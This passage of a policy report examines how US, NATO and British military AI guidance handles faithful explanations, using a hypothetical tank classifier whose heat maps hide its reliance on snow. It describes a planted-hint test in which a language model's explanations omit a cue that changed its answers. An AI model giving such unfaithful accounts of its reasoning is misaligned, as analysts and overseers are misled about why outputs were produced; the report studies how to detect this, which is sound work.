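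NATO's strategy calls for an alliance-wide system of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, with facilities that can determine whether an application complies with the principles. But NATO also wrote in the strategy that it still needed to know more about which skilled testers, safety bodies and certification services were available.

Multi-purpose models also make such tests harder to design. Evaluators who find that a language model's explanations are accurate when it sorts maintenance reports still know little about whether they are accurate when it compares satellite photographs. NATO's reliability principle requires "well-defined use cases", and a careful evaluator would test the explanations separately for each one.

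### "Objectively truthful responses"

The US document that comes closest to requiring truth is the AI strategy memorandum issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. Its requirement concerns ideological "tuning". The memo "clarified" what the department means by Responsible AI, and said the department must not use models whose tuning interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". It gave the CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for objectivity as a primary criterion for buying models.

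The passage is aimed at ideology, but read literally it could also apply to explanations, because a language model that tells an analyst why it flagged a photograph is responding to a prompt. A benchmark for objectivity would most likely test statements about the world rather than explanations. A model could pass by correctly stating that the photograph shows a gun barrel, even though it had relied on the snow.

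The memo does not mention the 2020 principles. It orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy, and it creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The principles and Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so the board may be able to waive them.

Defense One (2026) went further and reported that "responsible AI" was among the "blockers" the strategy would eliminate. The memo's list of blockers includes testing, evaluation and certification, but not Responsible AI, which it redefines in a separate passage. The 2020 principles appear to remain in effect, since Congress's auditors still treated them as the basis of Responsible AI in October 2026. But the strategy emphasizes speed more than the checking those principles would need.

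### Whether the texts imply faithfulness

The ordinary meaning of "understanding" suggests that the US texts require faithful explanations, at least where people depend on them. An analyst who wrongly thinks the classifier looks for gun barrels does not understand it, even if they are confident in that belief.

Even a complete, readable log also won't help investigators find a fault if the reasons recorded in it are false. Suppose aircraft attack an empty snowfield because the classifier reported a tank there, and the log contains a false explanation that the classifier detected a gun barrel. Investigators might spend weeks looking for a fallen tree or a pipe that resembled a barrel, while the real fault stays in the model.

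Some of the Board's reasoning supports this view. The Board observed that explanations from DARPA's program could give a user "justifying or excusing reasons" for a decision. An officer who can defend an attack by citing an explanation has a moral stake in whether it was true, and so do the people under attack. The Board also held that commanders are responsible for using an AI system when their choice is voluntary, intentional and informed. A commander whom the system has misinformed has not made an informed choice. However, the Board meant information about how a system behaves, which can be accurate even when the system's stated reasons are not.

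Breaking Defense (2023) summarized the five principles as requiring that AI programs not be black boxes that produce biased or false results. This fairly describes what many people hoped the principles would achieve, but it is broader than the text of the principles.

The wording and history of the traceability principle favor a narrower reading, which requires the process of building the system to be transparent and auditable. The Board addressed explainable AI and black boxes outside this principle. Under this reading, a classifier that gives no explanations could comply if its records were complete and the right people understood in general how it worked.

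NIST made the accuracy of explanations a separate principle in 2021. When the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023, it did not add an equivalent.

The process reading better fits the principle's wording. But it shows only that a system may leave its outputs unexplained, and a false explanation is worse than none. An analyst without a heat map knows that they don't know what the classifier relies on, while the misleading map makes them stop wondering. If the analyst counts as relevant personnel, the map reduces the understanding that the principle is supposed to protect.

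The most defensible interpretation of the US principle is therefore that developers do not have to supply explanations, but any they do supply must not mislead people about something they need to know for their work. Under this interpretation, a heat map could be slightly off at the edges as long as it did not hide the snow.

The process rules can help to enforce this, because an explanation tool has its own methods and data. Anyone properly documenting the Berkeley team's second network, for example, would record that it learned to imitate human reasons. From that, an expert could tell not to rely on its sentences as an account of the first network. An analyst who sees only the finished sentence would need someone to tell them this.

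Even on this interpretation, none of these texts assigns anyone to compare an explanation with the computation that produced the output. Satisfied users are unlikely to ask for that comparison. A project with complete records, clear controls and high ratings could pass its reviews with the heat map still highlighting the gun barrel, unless its requirements included a test of the heat map.

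## How the principles become project requirements

Suppose a Pentagon project office wants software that scans satellite photographs and recommends possible targets for an analyst to review. A contractor builds it around the tank classifier and attaches a heat map to each recommendation. The heat maps highlight gun barrels, and nobody on the project knows yet that the classifier relies on snow.

The tool is not a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover it and only the general principles apply. Their phrase "appropriate understanding" is too vague to put in a contract or to test. Since 2021 the Pentagon has issued guidance to help project teams turn such phrases into practical tasks. The team could get the idea of testing the heat maps from that guidance or think of it themselves.

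### The six tenets and the 2022 plan

On 26 May 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks issued *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*. In this memorandum, the Department of Defense (2021) said that its behavior, processes and outcomes must reflect its ethical principles. It also set out tenets for the whole department. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) lists six, which could affect the imagined project as follows:

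| Tenet | What it could mean for the target tool |
|---|---|
| Governance | A named office answers for the tool and hears about problems |
| Warfighter trust | Analysts train with the tool, and testers check when it deserves trust |
| Product and acquisition | The contract and the engineering plan cover risks such as unrepresentative data |
| Requirements validation | The official list of what the tool must do includes Responsible AI |
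| Responsible AI ecosystem | The office shares methods with companies, universities and allies |
| Workforce | The department has people who can buy and test such a tool |

Requirements validation matters most for the heat maps, because testers normally check a system against its written requirements.

In June 2022 Hicks released the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, a 47-page plan for carrying out the tenets, with tasks, goals and estimated timelines for each. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* counts 64 of these tasks, or "lines of effort", and says they are meant to build the department's capability to support the principles. They are therefore mostly jobs for Pentagon offices, and they reach a project team through the tools and training those offices produce. FCW reports that the officials in charge of Responsible AI in each part of the department were also expected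 to share good examples and failure modes. If another project had already found a classifier that relied on the background of its photographs, its report could have warned this one.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that the principles were not enough to guide everything from development to operations. It called setting standard definitions a foundational task. Without them, two contractors could both promise an "explainable" tool, one meaning that every alert would come with a heat map and the other that someone had tested the heat maps.

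### Turning a concern into a test

The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) launched its voluntary Responsible AI Toolkit on 14 November 2023 (CDAO, *Responsible AI Toolkit*, 2023). The toolkit is a website where a team answers questions at each stage of a project and exports the answers as a file. The CDAO called it the cornerstone of the 2022 plan, but also a "minimum viable product", an early version with just enough features to be useful.

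*DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024), a set of slides by two defense officials, describes "gates" between the phases of a project. The gates are recommended considerations for moving to the next phase, so a project can apparently move on without satisfying them all. A "gate" filter on the website shows the most essential questions.

The toolkit's main part is the SHIELD assessment, whose letters stand for six activities: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect via continuous monitoring. "Hone operationalizations" means turning broad aims into things the team can measure.

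The assessment centers on statements of concern, which are short descriptions of a risk or an opportunity. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* tells teams in the ideation stage to estimate the likelihood and impact of each risk or opportunity and propose ways to address it. The target project's team might write, "The classifier may miss tanks in unfamiliar terrain," or "The heat map may not show what the classifier relied on."

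Later, CDAO's *SHIELD Assessment* asks whether every statement of concern has a method of assessment and benchmarks for success and failure. The team could test the concern about heat maps on 200 photographs. In each one, it would hide the area the map ranks highest, using a filler chosen in advance, then hide a random area of the same size instead and compare how much the classifier's score drops. The benchmark for success might be a larger drop for the highest-ranked area in at least 180 photographs. The gun-barrel maps would probably fail, since hiding the barrel hardly changes the score and a random area often covers some snow.

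SHIELD can therefore lead to a faithfulness test, but only if somebody on the team suspects that a convincing heat map could be false. Otherwise the team may answer the same questions with benchmarks for other things, such as how many tanks the classifier finds. In one question, the CDAO asks teams to look for qualities that are hard to measure, which might prompt the suspicion because faithfulness is one of them.

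The questions about data are more likely to reveal the snow problem. The CDAO asks whether the data represent the conditions in which people will use the system, whether the team collected too few examples of some classes, and whether the data contain irregularities. An engineer who sorted the tank photographs by season would see that almost all came from winter. The team could then add desert photographs and retrain the classifier before any analyst saw a heat map. But a team that didn't think to sort by season, and checked only the mix of tank models and camera types, might conclude that the data were representative.

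A project that treats its heat maps purely as part of the screen design would also leave nobody responsible for checking whether they are accurate. The toolkit includes a chart for recording who does each task, who gives final approval, who helps, who advises and who needs to be told. Johnson and Hanna's list of roles includes a user experience specialist, who would make the maps easy to read, and an AI testing specialist, who could check their accuracy.

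### What the CDAO asks about explanations

Most of the direct questions about explanations are in an appendix, CDAO's *Impact and Harm Assessment*, under "Traceability and Transparency". The target project could answer them like this:

| Question, in short | The project's answer |
|---|---|
| How will the system balance explainability and performance? | With an accurate deep network and added heat maps |
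| Are explanations that people can understand critical here? | Yes, because an analyst reviews each recommendation |
| Does the output include the explanation? | Yes, as a heat map |
| Is the system transparent, opaque or a black box? | Opaque |
| How will people with different expertise understand it? | Through training and documents written for each group |

The team could give all these answers honestly without testing a heat map. The question about balance also shows that DARPA's assumed trade-off between accuracy and explainability still influenced Pentagon guidance in 2023.

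The question about opacity comes closest to faithfulness. The CDAO calls a system transparent if people can know how it made a decision. A system is opaque if post hoc techniques can yield "an accurate inference of how the decision came about". A black box is a system that people cannot understand. The definition of opaque requires an accurate inference, and an explanation that accurately identifies how a decision came about is faithful.

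However, the definition concerns what is possible, and RISE, the random masking method from the DARPA program, could show that the snow raised the classifier's score. "Opaque" is therefore a reasonable description of the tank classifier, even though the contractor supplied a different method, which highlights gun barrels. To answer the follow-up question, the team has to explain why it made this design choice. It does not have to give evidence that the chosen technique is accurate, so it could answer before the contractor had produced any heat maps.

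Another question in the appendix is how a team will document a system when a particular decision can't be explained in an understandable way. So the CDAO accepted that some projects would use black boxes, provided that they kept adequate records. This fits the narrower reading of the traceability principle.

For the development stage, CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* repeats the question about including an explanation in the output, listing it with other documentation questions about data sources and labeling. The CDAO also asks whether the team has used tools for explainability, uncertainty or "competence estimation" to increase assurance and reduce human error, and how the team tracks whether people understand the resulting metrics correctly.

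That last question could reveal that an analyst has mistaken a score of 0.9 for a 90% chance that the photograph shows a tank. It might not reveal the problem with the heat map, because the map itself is wrong, and someone who takes the red gun barrel to mean that the barrel raised the score has read it correctly.

The CDAO also wants teams to measure users' "justified confidence" and asks whether it is acceptable and whether the team can increase it. The word "justified" is important, much like "appropriate" in DARPA's "appropriate" trust. For this tool, a faithful heat map should make analysts less confident about photographs from the desert. A project manager who reads only the question about increasing confidence could mistake that for a setback.

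Before deployment, CDAO's *SHIELD Integration & Deployment* asks how users will learn about the system's functions, limitations and errors, and whether the training worked. It also asks for a way to report incidents and investigate their root causes. These questions could expose the snow problem, but probably only after analysts had started missing tanks.

The CDAO does not specifically ask a team to check an explanation against the computation that produced the output, either in its questions for the ideation, assessment, development and deployment stages or in the appendix. The toolkit also has a testing and evaluation stage between development and deployment. If the team had written down its concern about the heat maps, testers would run the 200-photograph test during that stage.

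### Scoring the risk of a false heat map

The toolkit's risk guide, CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* (DAGR), helps a team decide which concerns deserve the most attention. It draws on a NIST risk framework that lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven qualities an AI system should have. DAGR sorts risks into social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors. A misleading heat map would fit best under operational factors, which include interaction between people and machines.

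A team first rates how likely each risk is, from very unlikely (up to about 20%) to very likely (above about 80%). It then rates the consequence as minor, modest, major or extreme, and looks up a score in a grid. In the CDAO's example, a likely risk with extreme consequences scores 12, and falls to 4 when the team makes it very unlikely. Both figures fit a scale on which the team rates likelihood and consequence from 1 to 4 and multiplies them:

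$$\text{risk score} = \text{likelihood} \times \text{consequence}$$

Suppose one team suspects that its heat maps don't show what the classifier relied on. It rates the risk as likely (3) with major consequences (3), for a score of 9. It tests the maps, replaces them with faithful ones and lowers the likelihood to very unlikely (1), which reduces the score to 3. Another team has never questioned its maps. It rates the same risk as very unlikely from the start, also scores 3, and does nothing. A senior official who sees only the final scores cannot tell the two projects apart.

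The CDAO leaves the acceptable level of risk to decision-makers, but gives an example in which every risk must score below 6, no risk of human or environmental harm may remain, and the total for each factor must stay below 30. The limit on totals can put more thorough teams at a disadvantage. A team that lists ten operational risks with a score of 4 each would exceed the limit with a total of 40, while a team that identifies only five of them would meet it with a total of 20.

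DAGR also covers systems that depend on each other. Suppose the target tool influences software that decides where drones should look next. The team estimates the strength of that influence, $w$, as a percentage, and adds a share of the tool's total for each factor to the drone software's total:

$$R_{\text{drones, combined}} = R_{\text{drones}} + w\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

If the tool has an operational total of 10 and the influence is 30%, the drone software's operational total rises by 3. The method is useful because it shows that a fault can spread. But the percentage is a judgment, and if the first team has underestimated its own risk, the second team's score will also be too low.

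DAGR's recommended order of work suits the tank classifier better than DAGR's arithmetic does. The CDAO advises teams to address risks from data first, then infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and finally the model's operation. The snow problem began in the data, so a team following this order would address its cause first.

The guide is voluntary, and its questions are not meant to determine whether a project proceeds. If a team misses its own threshold, the CDAO says only that someone at a suitable higher level should decide whether to field the system. Yet the CDAO's *Responsible AI* states that the department does not develop or deploy AI unless it is aligned with the ethical principles. A completed DAGR assessment is weak evidence for that claim because the scores depend heavily on what the team already suspected.

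### The tools list and DARPA's own toolkit

A team that decides to test its heat maps needs software. CDAO's *RAI Tools List* links about 70 open-source tools to questions in the SHIELD assessment. The tools are examples of what a team might use, and the CDAO planned to replace many of them with its own. It does not endorse any of them, and staff still need the usual approval before installing one. Being on such a list would therefore not show that a heat-map program's maps are faithful, and even some popular methods had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test.

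DARPA's program also produced a collection, the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). It includes the Rutgers team's framework for explaining by example, a description of Berkeley's driving model and the IHMC team's questionnaires. Kitware, a US software company, built the toolkit for DARPA. After the program ended, Kitware continued to develop the toolkit's package for making heat maps, which includes RISE.

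Different parts of XAITK would help the target project in very different ways. An engineer could use RISE to produce a second set of heat maps, which would probably highlight the snow. The same engineer could also use the explanation goodness checklist to collect high ratings for an explanation that points to the gun barrels.

Defense testers have a more direct route to these methods through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC. CDAO's *Statement on DoD 2024* describes JATIC as a program that develops publicly available software for AI testing and assurance. Kitware adapted XAITK's heat-map package to work with other JATIC software, so at least one part of DARPA's toolkit reached the people who write the Pentagon's testing tools. This does not show how often testers use it on real projects.

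The tester would also have to check any new heat map against the classifier. If the contractor's map highlights the barrel and the new RISE map highlights the snow, the tester could hide each area in turn and run the classifier again to see which one mattered more to the score.

### When a language model writes the reasons

The target tool might later replace its heat maps with a paragraph written by a language model, for example one stating that a photograph shows a tracked vehicle with a long gun beside a tree line. The CDAO released a generative AI version of its toolkit on 11 December 2024. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the toolkit provides assessments and tools for leaders of generative AI projects and puts into practice an earlier memorandum on identifying and dealing with the technology's risks.

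Language models make some of the original toolkit's questions too easy to answer yes to. A model can add an understandable explanation to every output and rewrite that explanation for an engineer, an analyst or a general. The project could then say that it includes explanations and serves people with different expertise, even if the explanations didn't give the real reasons for the outputs.

A better test would be to plant a hint. The project could run 500 photographs through the model twice, the second time with a note that the commander expects to find tanks in the area. Suppose the note reliably changes 40 answers to "tank", but only ten of the 40 explanations mention it. An analyst reading the other 30 would think those answers were based on the photographs alone, and might report them to the commander as independent confirmation.

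The project office could put such a test in its requirements, for instance by demanding that the model disclose the note in at least 38 of the 40 cases. This would give the contractor a definite standard to meet, though it would not prove that the model's other explanations were complete. The requirement would also remain in the contract if the guidance changed. Such a change is likely because the January 2026 strategy memorandum required the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it.

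### What contractors do with the questions

The contractor has most of the information needed to test the heat maps and may have little reason to volunteer it. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, met this problem when it tried out its own guidelines. These are worksheets for planning, development and deployment that vendors and officials fill in together. The unit published them in November 2021, and the CDAO's toolkit built on them two years later. The unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes how 11 vendors piloted the guidelines.

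Some vendors gave answers too short for officials to judge whether the project followed the guidelines. One did not want to explain how it checked for bias because it feared revealing commercial secrets. The unit promised confidentiality and said it needed only a description of the measurements the vendor used, not source code. The same solution would work for heat maps, since a vendor can keep the network private and still report how far the classifier's score fell when the highlighted areas were hidden.

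The unit also found that vendors often gave explainability techniques low priority because they were complicated to add to existing software or because the vendor lacked the staff. In many cases the department relied on vendors to monitor their own systems after deployment because it lacked suitable people or tools. To the unit's knowledge, nobody in the defense establishment had yet audited a deployed AI system.

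Under the guidelines, the process counts as successful when participants have identified and documented the problems, even if they have not solved them. The unit advised officials to tell vendors that the process is less about compliance than about bringing problems into the open. This encourages honesty, because a vendor who could lose a contract by admitting that a heat map might be wrong would probably keep quiet. But the target project could record "heat maps not tested for accuracy" as an open issue, finish its worksheets and deliver the tool anyway.

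A contract can add requirements. The unit recommended including Responsible AI work in the contract's initial statement of work, which sets out what the vendor must do, so that vendors can plan for it and price it. The unit estimated that each worksheet would take two to six hours, varying widely with risk. Testing 200 heat maps would take additional work, and a vendor who learns of it only after signing will want more money or time.

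The statement of work would also have to specify which standard applies. The unit noted that NIST and several other bodies had published standards for responsible AI, but the Pentagon had not said how they related to its own guidance. A project office could therefore use NIST's 2021 proposal that explanations should be accurate, but a vendor could not assume that the Pentagon expected it.

### NATO's planned certificate

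If the United States wanted to share the tool with allies, the allies might ask for some proof that the project had followed NATO's principles. NATO created its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 to help put the principles into practice. Each member country nominates one person from government, universities, business or civil society. Under its terms of reference, the board is to produce practical toolkits and a certification standard for responsible AI.

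NATO planned the certificate as a process standard, meaning it would assess how a team develops and manages its AI. An inspector might check that the target project had documented its data, trained its analysts and kept a list of risks. The project could pass these checks even though its heat maps were misleading, unless the standard also required explanations to be tested.

Until the standard was ready, project leaders in NATO's own organization were to assess themselves periodically against the principles. NATO's offices would have to follow the standard once the board issued it, but member countries could choose whether to. NATO also told the board not to create unnecessary barriers to adopting AI quickly. Given the gaps NATO acknowledged in its 2024 strategy, projects could not yet count on independent certification.

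Johnson and Hanna reported in February 2024 that the Pentagon's CDAO had meanwhile developed a version of its toolkit for NATO. Shared questions would make it easier for allies to compare projects, but allies would also adopt any gaps in those questions. For example, most stages of the American toolkit don't include a direct request to check explanations.

### Britain's senior officers and annual statements

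Britain's rules put more weight on named officials. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) published five ethical principles for AI in 2022. One of them, "understanding", covers a system's outputs as well as the system itself. The US traceability principle does not clearly cover outputs, so an auditor of the target tool would have better grounds under the British principle to ask why it had recommended a particular vehicle.

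In 2024 the MOD added more detailed directives in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that 17 organizations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, each named a senior officer for responsible AI in response. Every year these officers submit a statement on how their organization follows the ministry's AI policies, and they must support it with evidence that auditors can check.

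This is firmer than an invitation to answer questions on a website, because a particular person has to sign something that could turn out to be wrong. But the officers are responsible for having suitable processes in place, and the MOD says they do not develop, test or certify systems. An officer could truthfully report that the target project had an assurance plan, a trained team and a way to report problems. Whether the evidence included a test of the heat maps would depend on the team and its expert advisers.

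The MOD defines assurance as gathering evidence and arranging it into a logical argument about how much confidence a system deserves. For the target tool, the argument might be that the analyst can catch the classifier's mistakes because the heat map shows what the classifier relied on. With the argument written out, a reviewer could easily see its weak point and ask for evidence that the map does show this. The same claim is easy to miss when it is spread over dozens of separate answers.

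The report describes the ministry's work on responsible AI as at a "formative stage". More than half of the organizations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority said they were not using AI yet. The ministry also admitted that it needed to get better at identifying which contractors genuinely follow responsible practices. A contractor's heat maps would be good practice, since the ministry could ask for the test results as well as the images.

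## Whether defense projects meet the requirements

Britain relies on officers' annual statements. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, asked ten defense bodies what each had done about Responsible AI on one project. It published the results on 14 October 2026 in GAO-27-107837, a review that a 2024 Senate report had called for.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news summary of the review, lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They answered the survey between 12 June and 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The projects included automatic target recognition, which is close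 to what the imagined target tool does, and agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

By February 2026 the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI and thought the real number was higher, so the survey covered less than 3% of them. The survey can show that a gap exists but not how common it is, and GAO warned that the results cannot be generalized to the whole department. Even with a random sample of ten, if four projects had a problem, the share across the department could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

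### What the ten projects reported

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Project requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Oversight bodies set up in guidance | Nine had done this or begun to |
| Oversight activities set up in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

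Each of the ten bodies had also taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to its project. They had therefore made more progress in deciding who oversees AI than in deciding what a project has to prove.

The four projects without matching requirements are the most worrying. Their testers would have no requirement based on the tenets to work from, and would test a project's heat maps only if someone thought of it. These projects may still have had other safety requirements. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also pointed out that some of the ten projects were at an early stage, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

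Monitoring could give the target project's team a second chance to find the snow problem. If alerts fell from 40 a week to two after the tool moved from a winter front to a desert, someone could investigate. But if the team trusted the heat maps, it might conclude that the desert had few tanks. Monitoring is most useful when analysts also check some of the photographs that the classifier did not flag.

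The answers about risk are harder to interpret. The six teams that had identified operational risks may be doing better than the four that had not, because those four may not have looked for any.

None of the ten projects had broken a binding rule by ignoring the tenets. Czyz told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, though the department had signaled that projects should follow them.

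The review does not appear to have examined explanations. GAO does not mention them in its key takeaways or recommendations, and they are missing from the survey results that EconoTimes, NPR and Bot Mutiny report. A survey of officials could not have established whether an explanation was faithful, because the official in charge of the target tool could honestly answer that it explains every alert even if the explanations were unfaithful.

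### Three people and a council without a charter

A project team that wants help with its heat maps could ask the CDAO's Responsible AI Division. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions there, including one for an AI ethicist, but by February 2026 the division had filled only three, or one for every 126 of the Pentagon's known uses of AI. Officials told GAO that better access to people who know the guidelines would help them apply Responsible AI.

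CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. In August 2025, the Pentagon had changed the CDAO's reporting line from the Deputy Secretary of Defense to the under secretary for research and engineering.

The Responsible AI Working Council, a permanent group set up in 2021, is supposed to let different parts of the department compare problems, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including the generative AI toolkit. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting information about other organizations' practices while it was building its own oversight structure.

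The survey took place almost entirely during this gap, so its results may look worse than if the council had been meeting. The council has since resumed, but it has no charter that sets out its responsibilities or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

The 2022 implementation plan was also behind schedule. In April 2026, almost four years after the plan's release, CDAO records listed 29 of its 64 lines of effort as unfinished. One of the first efforts the department completed was naming Responsible AI leads in its different parts. According to GAO, the CDAO's policy branch was running "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare uses of AI with existing policy to find gaps and safety problems.

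Some projects also lack access to the completed tools. The Marine Corps stated in a response that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. A team working with secret satellite photographs might therefore have to copy the toolkit's questions by hand or do without them.

GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing. The department agreed to both by email, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had carried out neither by 22 October. The department had also partly agreed to an earlier GAO recommendation to set a timeline for defining its AI workforce. It produced a plan in August 2024 but had sent no further information by September 2025. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out such earlier recommendations.

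### Models that suppliers keep secret

Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force said in a survey response that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in data, algorithms or model characteristics. The 2020 traceability principle requires this transparency.

This is one response from one service, so it does not show how many suppliers withhold such information. It is consistent with what the Defense Innovation Unit found in 2022, when a vendor would not explain how it checked for bias. The problem seems likely to grow. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on its new AI policy.

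The methods from DARPA's program do not give anyone access to a company's records. Suppose the contractor for the target tool had licensed the tank classifier from a supplier that keeps its training photographs secret. An engineer could not sort the photographs by season, and an auditor could not find out that almost all of the tank photographs came from a winter exercise. The analyst might take an excellent training course and still not know about the data source that caused the fault.

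The engineer could still test the heat maps. RISE and the deletion test need only the model's inputs and outputs, so the project could find out that the classifier relies on snow without knowing how the supplier built it. If the software returned the word "tank" without a score, the tests would be cruder but still possible, because hiding the snow might change the label. The planted-hint test for language models also needs only inputs and outputs. Network dissection and weight randomization need access to the network itself, and influence functions need the training data as well.

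Secrecy therefore harms traceability much more than it harms the testing of explanations. A project may lack a datasheet because its supplier won't share its data, but that is a poor excuse for leaving its heat maps untested. Outside tests could show that snow raises the classifier's score for "tank", but the engineer would still have to guess which training photographs caused this, and only the supplier could retrain the classifier on better ones.

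A contract can require a supplier to share records, or at least to let a cleared auditor inspect them, but a buyer has the most leverage before signing. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share some of a mapping model's outputs with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the data rights when it awarded the contract. In the same review of AI purchases, GAO found that the Pentagon was one of four agencies whose policies did not require officials to collect lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms work for data rights and testing. A project office could therefore sign a contract without a clause that another office had already used to get records from a secretive supplier.

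### How the January 2026 strategy redefined Responsible AI

The survey answers predate Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memorandum, which changed what the department expects of AI projects. Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and set up seven "pace-setting projects", including one on AI agents for planning and managing battles. Each project has a single accountable leader who must demonstrate progress every month.

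Until then, Responsible AI had meant putting the 2020 principles into practice. Under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", the Department of War gave it two new conditions, the ban on ideological tuning and a requirement that models be free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

Neither condition requires anyone to understand a model. A supplier could meet both while keeping its data, algorithms and testing secret. In the strategy, "transparent" describes the measures of success that competing teams should use, and "interpretable" appears once, in a line about the results of a project on deterrence. Nothing in the strategy covers tracing or explaining a model's outputs.

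The 2020 principles remain in effect because Hegseth did not rescind them, but they are weaker than before. The new definition's priorities have little to do with traceability. The CDAO must align its guidance with the strategy, and in doing so it could rewrite or drop the questions that lead project teams to think about explanations.

Some of the strategy's practical orders could affect explanations more than the new definition does. Hegseth wanted the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A faithfulness test applies only to the model tested, and a new version may rely on different evidence. If the target tool's supplier replaced its model every two months, a test from January would be out of date by March.

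The strategy also bases future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. Analysts may well use a tool more when they like its explanations, so the misleading heat maps could help the target tool keep its funding. Hoffman and colleagues had met the same problem when they considered using adoption to evaluate explanations. The effect on missions is a better measure, but it would reveal the fault only after the classifier had missed tanks that someone later found.

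One order requires program managers to insist on modular systems, with documented interfaces that let another company connect its software without the main contractor's help. This could help when suppliers are secretive, because an independent tester could use such an interface to submit altered photographs to the classifier and read the scores. The documentation would have to explain how to connect to the classifier, but not which photographs were used to train it.

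### What the June 2026 memorandum requires

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers all of US national security and replaced the Biden administration's NSM-25. The 2020 principles predate NSM-25, so its repeal did not remove them. But the Secretary of War must now update all relevant policies to match NSPM-11, which does not mention the principles.

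The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term:

| Term | Definition, in short | The tank classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required under given conditions | Passes in winter |
| Robust | Keeps up its performance in varied conditions, even unintended ones | Fails in the desert |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behavior toward set objectives | Passes if engineers can retrain it |
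| Controllable | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it | Passes if someone checks for missed tanks |

The robustness requirement is useful because a test in varied conditions would catch the classifier's failure even if nobody had thought about snow. But a system could meet all four requirements and still give false reasons for its outputs. A project might read "operation" to include how a system reaches an output, but it would be easier to monitor only the system's error rate.

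Commanders and agency heads remain accountable under the memorandum, but the obligations it lists in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It does not require commanders to understand a system before it is used. The closest provision orders a training curriculum on the capabilities and limitations of current AI. Analysts could usefully learn from such a course that heat maps can be wrong, but not whether a particular heat map on their screens is wrong.

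The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable a system the military depends on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, connects this requirement to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

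The ban on unapproved changes also helps with explanations. Without it, a supplier could quietly replace the model behind the target tool, and nobody would know that the old test results no longer applied. But the government can know when a model changes without knowing how the supplier built it. In both 2026 documents, the government used its buying power to gain control over what it may do with a model, but did not ask for the records that the Air Force found lacking.

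The memorandum could do most for faithfulness through testing. The Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating national security AI. If those methods included checking explanations against the model, every project that used them would perform that check. The memorandum does not require it. Nguyen makes the general point that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it.

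The Secretary also had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The department does not appear to have published one. NSPM-11 does not require the update to keep or remove the 2023 version's rule on explainable technologies.

### The argument over speed

Hegseth bases his case on the view that military AI is a race. In the strategy, he told the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what people intend. In a January speech, he complained about committees that take months or years. The White House also blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption while competitors fielded AI with little regard for human oversight. Annett and Giordano write in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary who now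 oversees the CDAO, has argued that the department historically deployed too little AI.

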